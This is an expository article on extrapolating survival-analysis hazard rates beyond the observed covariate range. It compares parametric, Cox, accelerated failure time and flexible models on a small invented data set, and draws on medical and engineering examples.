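# Estimating Hazard Rates Outside the Observed Covariate Range

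## Hazard rates, covariates and the observed range

Survival analysis is the statistical study of the time until an event, such as the death of a patient or the breakdown of a machine. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which is the probability of failure per unit of time among units that have not yet failed. A "failure" is the event being studied, and a "unit" is the patient, machine or other thing it can happen to. Hazard rates usually depend on conditions such as temperature or dose. For example, many components wear out sooner when they run hot. Statisticians call these measured conditions covariates and fit models that link them to the hazard rate.

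It is difficult to estimate a hazard rate at a covariate value where no unit has ever been at risk, such as a temperature the laboratory never used, a dose nobody has taken, or a capability level above that of any AI system in service. A fitted model will still return a number there, but that number depends partly on the failure records and partly on the mathematical shape the analyst chose. The analyst can check that shape only at covariate values where there are records.

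### The hazard rate and the survival function

Let T be the time at which a unit fails. The survival function is the probability that the unit lasts at least until time t:

S(t) = Pr(T ≥ t)

It starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall. The hazard rate describes the same lifetimes moment by moment:

h(t) = the limit, as Δt shrinks to 0, of Pr(t ≤ T < t + Δt | T ≥ t) / Δt

The vertical bar means "given that". The numerator is the chance that a unit fails in the next short interval, given that it has lasted until t. Dividing by the length of the interval turns that chance into a rate. A rate, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. If the hazard stays at 2 per year, about 14% of units last the year.

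Either function determines the other. Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, derives the link through the cumulative hazard H(t), which is the sum (strictly, the integral) of the hazard from time 0 to t:

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

If the hazard is a constant h, then H(t) = ht, survival is exp(−ht) and the mean lifetime is 1/h. Rodríguez considers this case probably too simple to be useful on its own in applications, but the arithmetic is easy to follow.

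With a covariate x, the hazard becomes h(t | x), the hazard at time t for a unit whose covariate value is x. The baseline hazard is the hazard over time at some reference value x₀:

h₀(t) = h(t | x₀)

The baseline hazard describes how the hazard varies over time for a reference unit with covariate value x₀. A model then has to specify how this pattern changes as x moves away from x₀.

### Censoring and exposure

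When a study ends, some units have usually not failed. Others have dropped out of contact or had a different event that makes further follow-up impossible. In each case the lifetime T is censored, which means the analyst knows only that T > c, where c is the time the unit was last seen working. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, stress that standard methods need censoring to be uninformative, meaning that units that leave at a given time face the same later hazard as units that stay. Patients who quit a trial because the drug is making them ill break that condition, and the remaining group looks healthier than it should.

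Counting failures alone is a poor guide even when censoring is harmless, because the count leaves out how long patients went before failing. In a lung cancer trial that Clark and colleagues use as an illustration, 70 of 86 patients (81%) relapsed after radiotherapy alone, and 54 of 78 (69%) relapsed after radiotherapy plus chemotherapy. The median time to relapse was 232 days in the first group and 402 in the second.

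Exposure puts the time back in. It is the total time units have spent under observation and at risk, E = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ, where tᵢ is the time for which unit i was under observation. Its natural measure here is the unit-year, one unit at risk for one year. For a constant hazard, the best estimate turns out to be failures divided by exposure, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Rodríguez, in *Censoring and The Likelihood Function*, starts from what each unit contributes to the likelihood, the probability of the record under a given h. A unit that fails at time t contributes h × exp(−ht), and a censored unit contributes exp(−ht), the chance of lasting that long. Multiplying over all units, with D failures in total, gives

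L = h^D × exp(−hE), so log L = D log h − hE

The slope of log L with respect to h is D/h − E. Setting it to zero gives

ĥ = D / E

A censored unit therefore adds nothing to the numerator, but its time at risk counts in full in the denominator. Leaving out censored units inflates the estimate. Suppose 10,000 units run for a year and 20 of them fail, each about halfway through. The right estimate is close to 20/10,000, or 0.002 per unit-year. An analyst who kept only the failed units would divide 20 by 10 unit-years and get 2 per unit-year, which is a thousand times too high.

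The same derivation gives the estimate a variance of D/E². Rocke (2024), in *Basic Quantities and Models*, writes this in terms of the rate and the number of failures, as h²/D, so the relative precision depends only on the number of failures. With 20 failures, the standard error is about 22% of the estimate, however long the units were observed.

### An invented data set

All the worked calculations use one small invented record. In it, units have run at three levels of a single covariate. The level could be a temperature setting, a dose or a step on a scale of AI capability.

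| Level | Exposure (unit-years) | Failures | Failures per 1,000 unit-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 40 | 4 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 80 | 8 |

We assume the hazard is constant over time within each level, so that only the covariate's effect is in doubt. The target value x* is level 6, where nobody has run a unit.

The hazard rate doubles from each level to the next. The three rates are based on 140 failures, which can support a fairly confident statement about levels 1 to 3. Whether the doubling is real and whether the record justifies extending it beyond level 3 are separate questions.

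### Interpolation and extrapolation

The observed range in this record runs from level 1 to level 3, so an estimate at level 2.5 is interpolation and one at level 6 is extrapolation. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, separate the two by the support of the covariate, which is roughly the set of values that the process behind the data can produce. Ordinary assumptions such as smoothness are enough to estimate a curve inside the support, but Pfister and Bühlmann show that estimation outside it is impossible without a further assumption about how the curve continues.

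If two hazard curves agree at levels 1, 2 and 3 but differ above level 3, both give every possible record from those three levels the same probability. So no such record, however long, can be evidence for one curve over the other.

If units run only at whole levels, level 2.5 is also outside the support by Pfister and Bühlmann's strict definition. In practice, this gap is much less of a concern than the one at level 6. The hazard has been measured at levels 2 and 3, so an estimate for level 2.5 between 4 and 8 per 1,000 unit-years is wrong only if the hazard spikes or dips between those levels. For level 6, the nearest measurement is three levels below, and there are none above.

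### Along the covariate, or beyond the end of follow-up

A hazard estimate can extrapolate to covariate values at which no unit has been observed, or to ages that no unit has reached, even at an observed covariate value. The two are easy to confuse because total exposure does not show how long each unit was observed. Ten thousand unit-years may come from 10,000 units observed for one year or from 1,000 units observed for ten, and only the second set includes data on year nine. At level 3, the constant-hazard formula gives a mean lifetime of 125 years. If each unit was observed for one year, that figure assumes that the hazard stays constant for more than a century.

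The best-documented cases of extrapolation in time come from medicine, because health agencies have to estimate lifetime benefits from trials that last a few years. In *Survival Extrapolation Incorporating General Population Mortality Using Excess Hazard and Cure Models*, Sweeting, Rutherford and colleagues (2023) analysed data on 686 breast cancer patients, with 171 deaths in 2,480 person-years, or about 69 deaths per 1,000 person-years. The longest follow-up was 7.3 years. They fitted seven standard survival models to the patients with lower-grade tumours and estimated how many of the next 30 years these patients would live on average. The estimates ranged from 7.5 to 14.3 years.

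Goodness of fit did not separate two of the seven models, the gamma and the log-logistic, which scored 840.2 and 840.3 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Yet by year 20 the hazard in the gamma model was still rising, at 2.9 times its average rate, while the hazard in the log-logistic model had peaked and was falling towards the death rate of the general population.

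Such disagreements affect decisions about which treatments to fund. Latimer and Adler (2022), in *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival*, describe how NICE, which advises the English health service on these decisions, appraised the cancer drug pembrolizumab. Its committee found four approaches to survival modelling credible. Across these approaches, estimates of the drug's benefit ranged from 0.50 to 1.07 quality-adjusted life years (years of life, weighted by health) per patient, and the estimated cost of each such year was twice as high in the least optimistic analysis as in the most optimistic.

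Extrapolation in time can at least draw on outside data. Population life tables show roughly how fast people of a given age die of other causes, and longer follow-up eventually supplies the missing years. Even so, these data can help less than they seem to. When Sweeting and colleagues added population death rates to their seven models, the estimates still differed widely. They converged, at 13.5 to 17.5 years, once the models also allowed for some patients being cured. This new range barely overlaps the old one, so most of the agreement came from a shared assumption about cure and gives little reassurance to anyone who doubts that assumption.

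Engineers are more familiar with extrapolating in the other direction, from severe conditions to ordinary use. A product built to last for years will rarely fail in a test of practical length, so manufacturers run accelerated tests, in which they heat the parts or raise the voltage to make failures come quickly, and extrapolate from the results. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose builders may have eight months to test components that must last 10 or 15 years. Accelerated tests always require extrapolation along the covariate, and often in time as well.

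Sometimes the assumption behind the calculation is obvious. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week the median drops to about 10 months, provided that faster use doesn't change the number of loads to failure. Other assumptions are harder to see, such as the scale on which a covariate enters the model. In a study of spring fatigue, the estimated time by which a tenth of the springs would fail was 900 million cycles with the spring's stroke on a logarithmic scale and 84 million with it on a linear scale. The data somewhat favoured the logarithmic scale but did not rule out the linear one, and the engineers chose between them using their experience with similar materials.

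A closer fit can make the extrapolation worse. Escobar and Meeker describe a test that raised temperature and current together, where adding a term to the model improved the fit at the harsh test conditions. When extrapolated to ordinary use, the model with the extra term implied that milder conditions would shorten the product's life. An engineer can see that this is absurd, but a wrong answer may look reasonable at level 6 of an unfamiliar covariate, where nobody has a firm idea of what to expect.

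Observing the units for longer does not extend the covariate range, because units at level 3 stay at level 3 as they age. Failures at a higher level can be recorded only after someone puts units at risk there.

### What a confidence interval covers

The confidence interval that statistical software reports beside each estimate measures only sampling error, which is how much the estimate would vary if the same process produced new records of the same size. Readers often take it to cover all the uncertainty. For level 3 of the invented record, the variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 6.2 to 9.8 failures per 1,000 unit-years, and for level 1 it gives 1.1 to 2.9.

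The 95% is how often such intervals would contain the true value over very many studies "if all the assumptions used to compute the intervals were correct", according to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings. Many readers miss this. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found misunderstandings of intervals in every population that researchers had studied, including people with long experience.

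The interval at level 3 rests on three modest assumptions: a constant hazard, independent failures and uninformative censoring. An analyst can partly check these, for example by seeing whether the failures bunch in the first months. An interval at level 6 also needs a functional form, which is an assumed mathematical relationship between level and hazard, and there are no failures at level 6 to test it. Escobar and Meeker warn that accelerated test data generally have very little power to detect any but the most serious model faults, and that they typically offer no useful diagnostic information near ordinary operating conditions.

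The interval for level 6 will usually be wider than the one for level 3, because errors in the coefficients have a larger effect outside the observed range. The software treats the shape of the curve as known, so the extra width can be mistaken for a full allowance for the distance. More data make this problem harder to notice. With a hundred times the exposure and the same rates, the interval at level 3 would shrink to about 7.8 to 8.2. The interval at level 6 would also shrink, around whatever value the chosen shape gave.

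### The order of work

An analyst who needs a hazard rate for level 6 can begin by fitting several standard models to the record and computing each one's estimate at that level. The next step is to check whether level 6 lies inside the convex hull of the data, which for a single covariate is the interval from the lowest to the highest observed value, and how far away it is if it does not. The analyst then compares the models that fit about equally well, since the spread of their estimates at level 6 shows how much depends on the choice among them. If the spread is too wide to use, the analyst can bound the hazard instead of relying on a single curve, using weaker assumptions that other people can inspect and dispute, such as that the hazard never falls as the level rises. Gathering new data comes last because it is usually the most expensive step and, where failures hurt people, the most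 dangerous. By then the analyst knows what the new data are needed for, and can start at level 4 before anyone tries level 6.

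## What the standard survival models say at a value nobody has observed

The invented record has 140 failures at levels 1 to 3 and, by assumption, a constant hazard at each level. To reach level 6, an analyst has to choose a functional form for the link between level and hazard. Three simple candidates, each with two parameters a and b, are:

- log-linear: h(x) = exp(a + bx)
- power law: h(x) = a × x^b
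- straight line: h(x) = a + bx

All three are ordinary choices. Most survival software fits the log-linear form by default. Engineers use the power law for voltage, pressure and similar stresses, mainly because it has often fit data from such tests well. Escobar and Meeker class it as an empirical model without a formal basis in physics. The lecture slides *Failure Time Models* list 1 + s (the straight line), exp(s) and 1/(1 + s) as three forms for the effect of covariates on the hazard, where s is a weighted sum of the covariates.

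Fitting works as it did for a single level. The expected number of failures at level i is μᵢ = Eᵢ × h(xᵢ), exposure times hazard, and the best a and b are those that maximise Σ(dᵢ log μᵢ − μᵢ), where dᵢ is the number of failures at that level. The results, in failures per 1,000 unit-years, are:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Deviance | Level 6 | 95% interval at level 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
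| Record | 2 | 4 | 8 | | none | |
| Log-linear | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 64 | 28 to 147 |
| Power law | 1.8 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 0.9 | 19 | 12 to 30 |
| Straight line | 1.9 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 16 | 12 to 20 |

Deviance measures how far a model falls short of a perfect fit. It is twice the difference in log likelihood between the model and one that reproduces all three observed rates exactly. Three rates and two parameters leave one degree of freedom, so a test at the usual 5% level rejects a model only if its deviance exceeds 3.84. The deviances of the power law and the straight line are far below that. The log-linear model has zero deviance only because the invented rates double exactly, which real ones would not. The largest error is at level 2, where the straight line implies 47 failures and 40 were recorded, a gap of about one standard error.

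At level 6, the highest estimate is four times the lowest. The estimates of 16 and 19 both fall below the log-linear model's interval, and its estimate of 64 lies far above the other two intervals. The straight line has the narrowest interval, but that is no reason to trust it more. Fit statistics cannot show which model to choose, because the record contains nothing above level 3. At level 10, the three estimates would be 1,024, 37 and 27.

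Each form also has quirks that are easy to miss inside the observed range. The fitted straight line, 2.8x − 0.93, gives a negative hazard below level 0.33. The power law depends on where the scale starts. If someone had labelled the same three levels 11, 12 and 13, with the target at 16, the power law would give 45 instead of 19, while the log-linear and straight-line estimates would not change. This matters little for voltage, which has a true zero, but many scales start at an arbitrary point. The third form on the slides, 1/(1 + s), makes the mean lifetime a linear function of the level. It fits this record about as well as the power law, with a deviance of 0.9, but its fitted mean lifetime reaches zero at about level 3.8, where the hazard becomes infinite. At level 6 the formula gives a negative hazard.

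### How fast the interval widens

For the log-linear model, the standard error (SE) of the estimated log hazard at the target value has a short formula:

SE² = 1/D + (x* − x̄)² / Σ dᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here D is the total number of failures, 140, and x̄ is the average level at which they happened, 2.43. The first term is the uncertainty about the overall height of the curve. The second term comes from uncertainty about the slope, and it grows with the distance from x̄. In this record, the estimated hazard doubles with each level, with a 95% interval for that factor of 1.6 to 2.5. Any error in the factor compounds with each further level.

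| Level | Estimate per 1,000 unit-years | Standard error of the log hazard | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 3.3 to 4.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 6.5 to 9.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.20 | 11 to 24 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.31 | 17 to 59 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.42 | 28 to 147 |

Well outside the data, the standard error of the log hazard grows almost in proportion to the distance from the data. The ratio of the interval's upper limit to its lower limit on the hazard scale therefore grows much faster, from 1.5 at level 3 to 5.2 at level 6 and 32 at level 10. This widening does not account for the possibility that the model's assumed shape is wrong.

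### The Cox model

Few analysts want to assume a constant hazard over time, and most of them turn to the model that the statistician David Cox published in 1972. *survivalGPU* (2026), which describes software for fitting it to large data sets, calls it one of the most widely used models in survival analysis. With a single covariate it is

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

The baseline hazard h₀(t), here the hazard at level 0, can have any shape. The covariate multiplies it by the same factor at every time, which is the proportional hazards assumption. Statisticians call the model semi-parametric because the factor has a fixed formula and the baseline hazard does not.

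Cox found a way to estimate β without knowing the baseline. Suppose a unit fails at time tᵢ. The units still at risk at that moment form the risk set R(tᵢ). Given that one of them fails, the chance that it is the unit with covariate value xᵢ is its own hazard divided by the sum of all the hazards:

h₀(tᵢ) exp(βxᵢ) / Σ h₀(tᵢ) exp(βxⱼ) = exp(βxᵢ) / Σ exp(βxⱼ)

where the sums run over the units j in the risk set. The baseline cancels because everyone in the risk set shares it at that moment. Multiplying these chances over all the failures gives the partial likelihood, and the estimate of β is the value that makes it largest. (A record without failures has nothing to multiply.)

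The cancellation has a price. As *Survival stacking* (2021) points out, the partial likelihood provides no information about anyone's absolute risk, since the baseline appears nowhere in it. A hazard at the target value therefore needs another step. *Gone with the Record* (2022) derives it by holding β fixed, letting the cumulative baseline hazard jump at each failure time, and choosing the jumps that maximise the full likelihood. With one failure at a time, the best jump is

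ΔĤ₀(tᵢ) = 1 / Σ exp(βxⱼ)

Putting these jumps back into the full likelihood returns the partial likelihood, so both steps maximise the same function. The sum of the jumps up to time t, known as the Breslow estimator, is the cumulative baseline hazard. The estimate at the target value is then

Ĥ(t | x*) = exp(β̂x*) × Σ ΔĤ₀(tᵢ)

with the sum taken over failures up to time t. Smoothing the jumps turns them into a hazard rate, ĥ₀(t), and the hazard at the target is ĥ₀(t) × exp(β̂x*).

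This calculation can be done by hand for the invented record. Suppose 10,000 units ran at each level for one year, and ignore the small shrinkage of the risk set as units fail. If β is log 2, the three levels have relative hazards of 2, 4 and 8, so a failing unit comes from level 3 with probability 8/14. This equals level 3's share of the failures in the record, 80 out of 140. The shares at the other two levels also match, so log 2 is the estimate. Each failure adds 1/(10,000 × 14), or 1/140,000, to the cumulative baseline hazard. The 140 failures therefore add 0.001 over the year, giving a baseline hazard of 1 per 1,000 unit-years. Multiplying by 2⁶ gives 64 per 1,000 unit-years at level 6.

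This is the log-linear estimate again, with the same interval. If failures had bunched in the first month, the jumps would have bunched there too. The Cox model is flexible only in time, however. It requires the effect of the level to follow exp(βx), so its covariate part is as rigid as the first of the three curves. An analyst who chooses the model to avoid assumptions about shape still makes all the assumptions that matter at level 6.

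Therneau and Grambsch (2000) give an example with age in *Functional Form*. The Cox model implies that the ratio of risks between a 45-year-old and a 50-year-old is the same as between an 80-year-old and an 85-year-old. They write that thresholds are common in biological data, and that a risk may not begin to rise until after 65. A study that enrolled only people under 65 would then find β close to zero, and its estimated risk for someone aged 85 would be about the same as for someone aged 50.

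The exponential form is a convention that the analyst can change. *Gone with the Record* writes the partial likelihood with a general function of the covariates in place of exp(βx), and the baseline hazard still cancels. Applying the same steps to the same record with the straight-line form gives 16 at level 6. Both versions leave the baseline hazard unspecified.

The Cox model makes it hard to extrapolate in time by accident. *A comparison of survival models for prediction of eight-year revision risk*, a study of hip and knee replacements, notes that the model can predict outcomes only at times when events occurred in the original data. Grama and Jaunâtre (2018), in *Estimation of Extreme Survival Probabilities with Cox Model*, show the result on records of recurring bladder tumours. After the last observed time, the estimated survival curve is flat and well above zero, as though no tumour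 would ever return. To extend the curve, they have to assume that beyond some threshold the baseline hazard falls in inverse proportion to time. The flat line shows readers where the data end, but nothing similar marks the end of the observed covariate range. The same software that cannot go past year 10 will return a hazard for level 6 or level 60.

Newer models often have the same split between time and covariates. Jackson (2023) presents *survextrap*, software for extending trial results over patients' lifetimes, and warns that "short-term fit is a weak guide to long-term plausibility". The hazard is a flexible spline in time (a chain of polynomial pieces), and the user can place joints beyond the end of the data so that the uncertainty there includes changes nobody has yet seen. In the basic version, covariates enter through exp(βx), with no similar allowance for unobserved covariate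 values.

### The accelerated failure time model

The main alternative to proportional hazards is to suppose that the covariate changes the speed at which units age. The washing-machine bearing is a simple case, since a bearing that does 14 times as many loads a week gets through its life 14 times as fast. If θ is the speed at covariate value x relative to the baseline, usually modelled as exp(βx), then a unit at x that has run for time t is in the state of a baseline unit at time θt:

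S(t | x) = S₀(θt), so H(t | x) = H₀(θt)

Differentiating H(t | x) with respect to t gives the hazard:

h(t | x) = θ × h₀(θt)

*An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) derives the same formula for models in which a neural network outputs log θ. The θ inside the brackets sets which point of the baseline life the unit has reached, and the θ outside accounts for the unit passing through that life θ times as fast.

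If the baseline hazard is constant, the θ inside the brackets makes no difference, and the invented record gives 64 at level 6 under this model too. If the hazard changes with age, estimating it at a distant level requires the baseline hazard at ages nobody has observed. In another invented record, units at levels 0, 1 and 2 have ten years of follow-up at each level, and the rate of aging doubles with each level. Units at level 2 age four times as fast as those at level 0, so their ten years correspond to 40 baseline years, the limit of the data. At level 5 units age 32 times as fast, so the hazard at year 5 is 32 × h₀(160), which requires the baseline hazard 120 years beyond that limit. The record covers only the first 15 months of life at level 5, and only if the doubling continues.

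In an accelerated test, the observed units age faster than the target, so they may reach the equivalent of the target age during the test. If test conditions make the satellite component age 15 times as fast, eight months of testing cover ten years of ordinary use. This calculation depends on having the right acceleration factor. Escobar and Meeker cite the reliability engineer Evans, who considered acceleration factors of 10 reasonable and wrote that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". In the example, level 5 has a factor of 32 relative to level 0, and of 8 relative to the highest level with data.

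Past baseline year 40, the analyst has to supply a formula for h₀. Rodríguez gives the hazards of two common families: the Weibull, whose log hazard is linear in log time, and the Gompertz, whose log hazard is linear in time. The table adds the constant hazard and the log-logistic, and shows what happens at a fixed time t as the level, and with it θ, keeps rising.

| Baseline family | h₀(t) | θ × h₀(θt) as θ rises |
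| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | λ | grows in proportion to θ |
| Weibull | kλ^k t^(k−1) | grows in proportion to θ^k |
| Gompertz, rising | exp(α + γt) | grows faster than any power of θ |
| Log-logistic | kλ^k t^(k−1) / (1 + (λt)^k) | levels off at k/t |

The last row follows from rearranging the formula. Under the accelerated failure time model, a log-logistic baseline gives

h(t | x) = (k/t) × (θλt)^k / (1 + (θλt)^k)

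The fraction on the right is always below 1, so the hazard at time t stays below k/t, however high the level. Under the Cox model with a positive β, the hazard at time t grows without limit as the level rises.

Suppose k is 2 and the median life at level 0 is 50 years, so that λ is 0.02 per year. In year 5, the hazards at levels 0, 1 and 2 are about 4, 15 and 55 per 1,000 unit-years. They rise almost fourfold at each step, so an analyst might well see a log-linear pattern. If the ratio between levels 1 and 2 continued, the hazard at level 5 would be about 2,500. The log-logistic model gives 364, and its hazard in that year cannot exceed 400 at any level.

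The lower figure applies only to the few units at level 5 that survive to year 5. In this model, about 91% have failed by then, and the hazard peaked at 640 per 1,000 in the second year. A comparison of models at a distant target value should therefore include the survival curve as well as the hazard at a single time.

### The one family that is both

A model can satisfy proportional hazards and accelerated failure time together only if speeding up the clock has the same effect as multiplying the hazard. In terms of the cumulative hazard, H₀(θt) has to equal H₀(t) times a factor that depends on θ alone. Powers of t have this property:

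H₀(t) = (λt)^k, so H₀(θt) = θ^k × H₀(t)

This is the Weibull family, which includes the constant-hazard exponential as the case k = 1. Only this family satisfies the relation for every θ. Escobar and Meeker state the result for the Weibull, as does Rocke (2024) in *Parametric Survival Regression*, which lists the exponential separately.

The overlap makes coefficients easy to misread. If k = 2 and the clock doubles in speed with each level, the hazard quadruples with each level and rises by a factor of 1,024 from level 1 to level 6. An analyst who mistook the doubling for a hazard ratio would get a factor of 32. Rocke also warns that software for the accelerated failure time version usually reports coefficients with the opposite sign from a Cox fit, because it models the log of the survival time. Overlooking this reverses the extrapolation and makes a harmful covariate look protective.

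For other families the choice between the two kinds of model matters. One option is to fit a larger model that contains both. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* describes the extended hazard model,

h(t | x) = h₀(t × exp(f₁(x))) × exp(f₂(x))

where f₁ speeds up the clock and f₂ multiplies the hazard. Setting f₁ to zero gives proportional hazards, and setting the two functions equal gives accelerated failure time. Within the observed range, the data can then show which is closer to the truth. At x*, however, the analyst needs a value for each function, and now has two curves to extrapolate instead of one.

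### Flexible methods past the last data point

An analyst who distrusts all these formulas may prefer a method that learns the shape of the curve from the data. This is often a good idea inside the observed range. Outside it, the predictions follow a default that is built into the method and that its users may never have considered. The table shows these defaults for the invented record, assuming a constant hazard over time.

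| Method | Behaviour above level 3 | Estimate at level 6, per 1,000 unit-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted cubic spline for the log hazard | keeps the slope it had at the last knot | 64 |
| Survival forest | repeats the estimate for the highest group | about 8, or lower |
| Local (Beran) estimator, smooth weights | approaches the estimate at the nearest level | about 8 |
| Local (Beran) estimator, window under three levels wide on each side | has no data to use | undefined, or 0 |
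| Gaussian process for the log hazard | returns to the prior mean | 4.7, if that mean is the pooled rate |
| ReLU neural network for the log hazard | soon becomes a straight line | 64, if the network has learned the doubling |

A cubic spline is a curve made of cubic pieces that join smoothly at points called knots. *Non-linear relationships in clinical research* notes that such curves behave erratically before the first knot and after the last, so analysts commonly force them to be straight there. According to *Modeling non-linear relationships in epidemiological data*, this restriction is meant to improve the curve in the tails, where data are scarce. That purpose gives no reason to think the true relationship is straight three levels beyond the sample. In a Cox model, the log hazard is therefore linear in the tail, with a slope that depends heavily on the data near the last knot.

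The spline's interval reflects more of the uncertainty. With knots at levels 1, 2 and 3, the spline has the log-linear model's parameters plus one that lets the curve bend. Its estimate for the invented record is still 64, since the doubling is exact, but the 95% interval at level 6 widens from 28–147 to about 11–376, which includes the power-law and straight-line estimates. However, the interval covers only uncertainty about the bend between levels 1 and 3, and the spline treats the curve as straight above level 3.

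Tree methods have the opposite default. A decision tree splits units into groups by whether a covariate is above or below a threshold, and a random forest averages many such trees. *Random survival forests* (2008) extended the method to censored data to avoid restrictive assumptions such as proportional hazards. But a tree can place thresholds only between observed values, so a unit at level 6, or even level 600, goes into the same group as the units at level 3. Trees that never separated level 3 from level 2 give 6 per 1,000, the pooled rate for the two levels, which lowers the forest's average.

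*Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) explains that in ordinary regression, a random forest's prediction is a weighted average of the training responses, so it can never fall outside their range. The paper describes an attempt to forecast corn yields from weather. Some years were hotter and drier than any in the training data, and the forest did no better than a plain linear regression.

Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, adapt forests to extrapolate beyond the observed range. They transform the predictor and the response to a common scale on which, for a broad class of models, the relationship becomes roughly linear near the edge of the data. They use the forest inside the range and the line beyond it, and they prove that the relative error shrinks over a region somewhat larger than the training data. They also say that no single method is best in all applications. Their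 method learns the transformation from how observations thin out towards the extremes, and a test run at three fixed levels provides no such pattern.

Local estimators predict from the most similar units. The standard one in survival analysis is the Beran estimator, which *KESurv* (2026) describes as a localised version of the Kaplan–Meier curve, the usual step-shaped estimate of survival. At each failure time it divides a weighted count of failures by a weighted count of units at risk, with more weight on units close to the target. The estimate at level 6 therefore depends on the weights. The bell-shaped weights in *SurvBeX* (2023) give every unit some influence, but their relative sizes determine the estimate. If the weight falls off as exp(−distance²), a unit at level 3 has about 1,100 times the weight of one at level 2 when the target is level 6, so the estimate is the level 3 hazard,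 8 per 1,000. A survival forest or a Beran estimator also tends to give the estimate the same precision as the nearest data, so the interval may be no wider at level 6 than at level 3.

With a hard cut-off the result can be worse. *Deep Kernel Survival Analysis and Subject-Specific Survival Time Prediction Intervals* (Chen, 2020) gives the example of using only the data within a set distance of the target. If that distance is one level, no unit in the invented record qualifies for a target of 6, so both counts are zero and the hazard is an undefined 0/0. Chen mentions that in practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. With the hard cut-off, the software would then report a hazard of exactly zero, and therefore certain survival, where it has no data. Bell-shaped weights cause a similar problem farther from the data, where they become negligible next to the constant.

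A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves. The analyst first chooses an average curve, called the prior mean, and specifies how strongly the values at any two points are related. The data then update the distribution. In survival analysis, *Bayesian Modeling with Gaussian Processes using the GPstuff Toolbox* (2012) replaces the linear covariate term of the Cox model with a Gaussian process, so the covariate effect no longer has to be linear. Beyond the data, though, the estimate drifts back to the prior mean. *Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes* (2023) gives an informal proof that this happens with every regular stationary process, meaning one in which the relation between two points depends only on how far apart they are.

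How soon the estimate returns to the prior mean depends on the length scale. With the pooled rate of 4.7 per 1,000 as the prior mean, a length scale of one level and the usual bell-shaped relation, the estimate falls from about 8 at level 3 to 6.9 at level 4, and is back to 4.7 at level 6. The hazard doubled at every observed level, yet the estimate starts to fall just after the last one. This drift can also appear in a gap within the data. When *Gaussian Process with dissolution spline kernel* (2024) removed the measurements at two time points from drug dissolution curves, the fitted curve no longer rose steadily, as a dissolution curve should.

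Returning to a stated curve can be useful if someone chose it carefully. The model in *Gaussian Processes for Survival Analysis* (2016) multiplies a baseline hazard chosen by an expert, such as a Weibull, by a random correction that the data determine. It describes the hazard over time, but the same construction would work along a covariate. If an analyst made the log-linear curve the prior mean, the estimate at level 6 would be close to that curve, and the interval would widen to the width the prior allowed. The curve and the width would both be assumptions, but the analyst would have written them down beforehand, and a reader could object to them.

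Neural networks are harder to predict. *Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression* (2019) replaces βx in the Cox model with a network's output g(x), so the hazard is h₀(t) × exp(g(x)), and its value outside the training data depends on how g extrapolates. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly becomes linear along any direction away from the origin. Since g is the log hazard up to a term that doesn't depend on x, the survival model can be flexible inside the observed range but becomes log-linear outside it, with a slope that depends on the fit that training happened to reach near the edge of the data.

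In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight data sets of images and text and tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data. The predictions tended to move towards a constant rather than follow a straight line. That constant was close to the best single prediction that ignores the input. Kang and colleagues trace this to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals, so the network's fixed terms largely determine the output. They also found exceptions, such as inputs designed to cause wrong predictions. The two results may be compatible, since a rotated or noisy image is unfamiliar without being far out along any one direction. For a single covariate such as the level, the straight-line result seems the better guide.

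The constant prediction is cautious in image classification because it spreads the probability over all the classes, but for a hazard it may understate the risk. The best constant for the invented record is failures divided by exposure, or 4.7 per 1,000, and a network that drifted towards it would predict a lower hazard at level 6 than at level 3.

An analyst also cannot reliably work out the tail from the design of the network. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, diverged on both sides when measured, although the shape of a single unit suggests that the network would flatten out on one side. A single unit grows along a straight line on one side and goes to zero on the other. It is safer to evaluate the fitted model at levels 3, 4, 5, 6 and well beyond, plot the log hazard, and repeat this for several training runs, since networks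 that agree up to level 3 may have different slopes after it.

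## Checking whether the data cover the target: positivity, convex hull and distance

Most of the models above return a hazard rate for level 6 with no sign that the record stops at level 3. With one covariate this does little harm, because the analyst can look up the highest observed level. With several, a target can have an ordinary value on each covariate even though no unit has ever had that combination of values. Analysts can check for this before fitting a model. The checks use the covariate values and the exposure but not the failures, so the results apply to every model with the same covariates.

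### Positivity

The underlying condition is positivity, which means that every covariate value in question occurs with positive probability in the population studied. For a covariate with separate values, such as the level in the invented record, positivity at the target value is

Pr(X = x*) > 0

Hazards usually depend on other covariates too, such as a unit's age or workload. If Z stands for these, and the analyst wants the hazard at x* for every kind of unit in the population, the condition becomes

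Pr(X = x* | Z = z) > 0 for every z with Pr(Z = z) > 0

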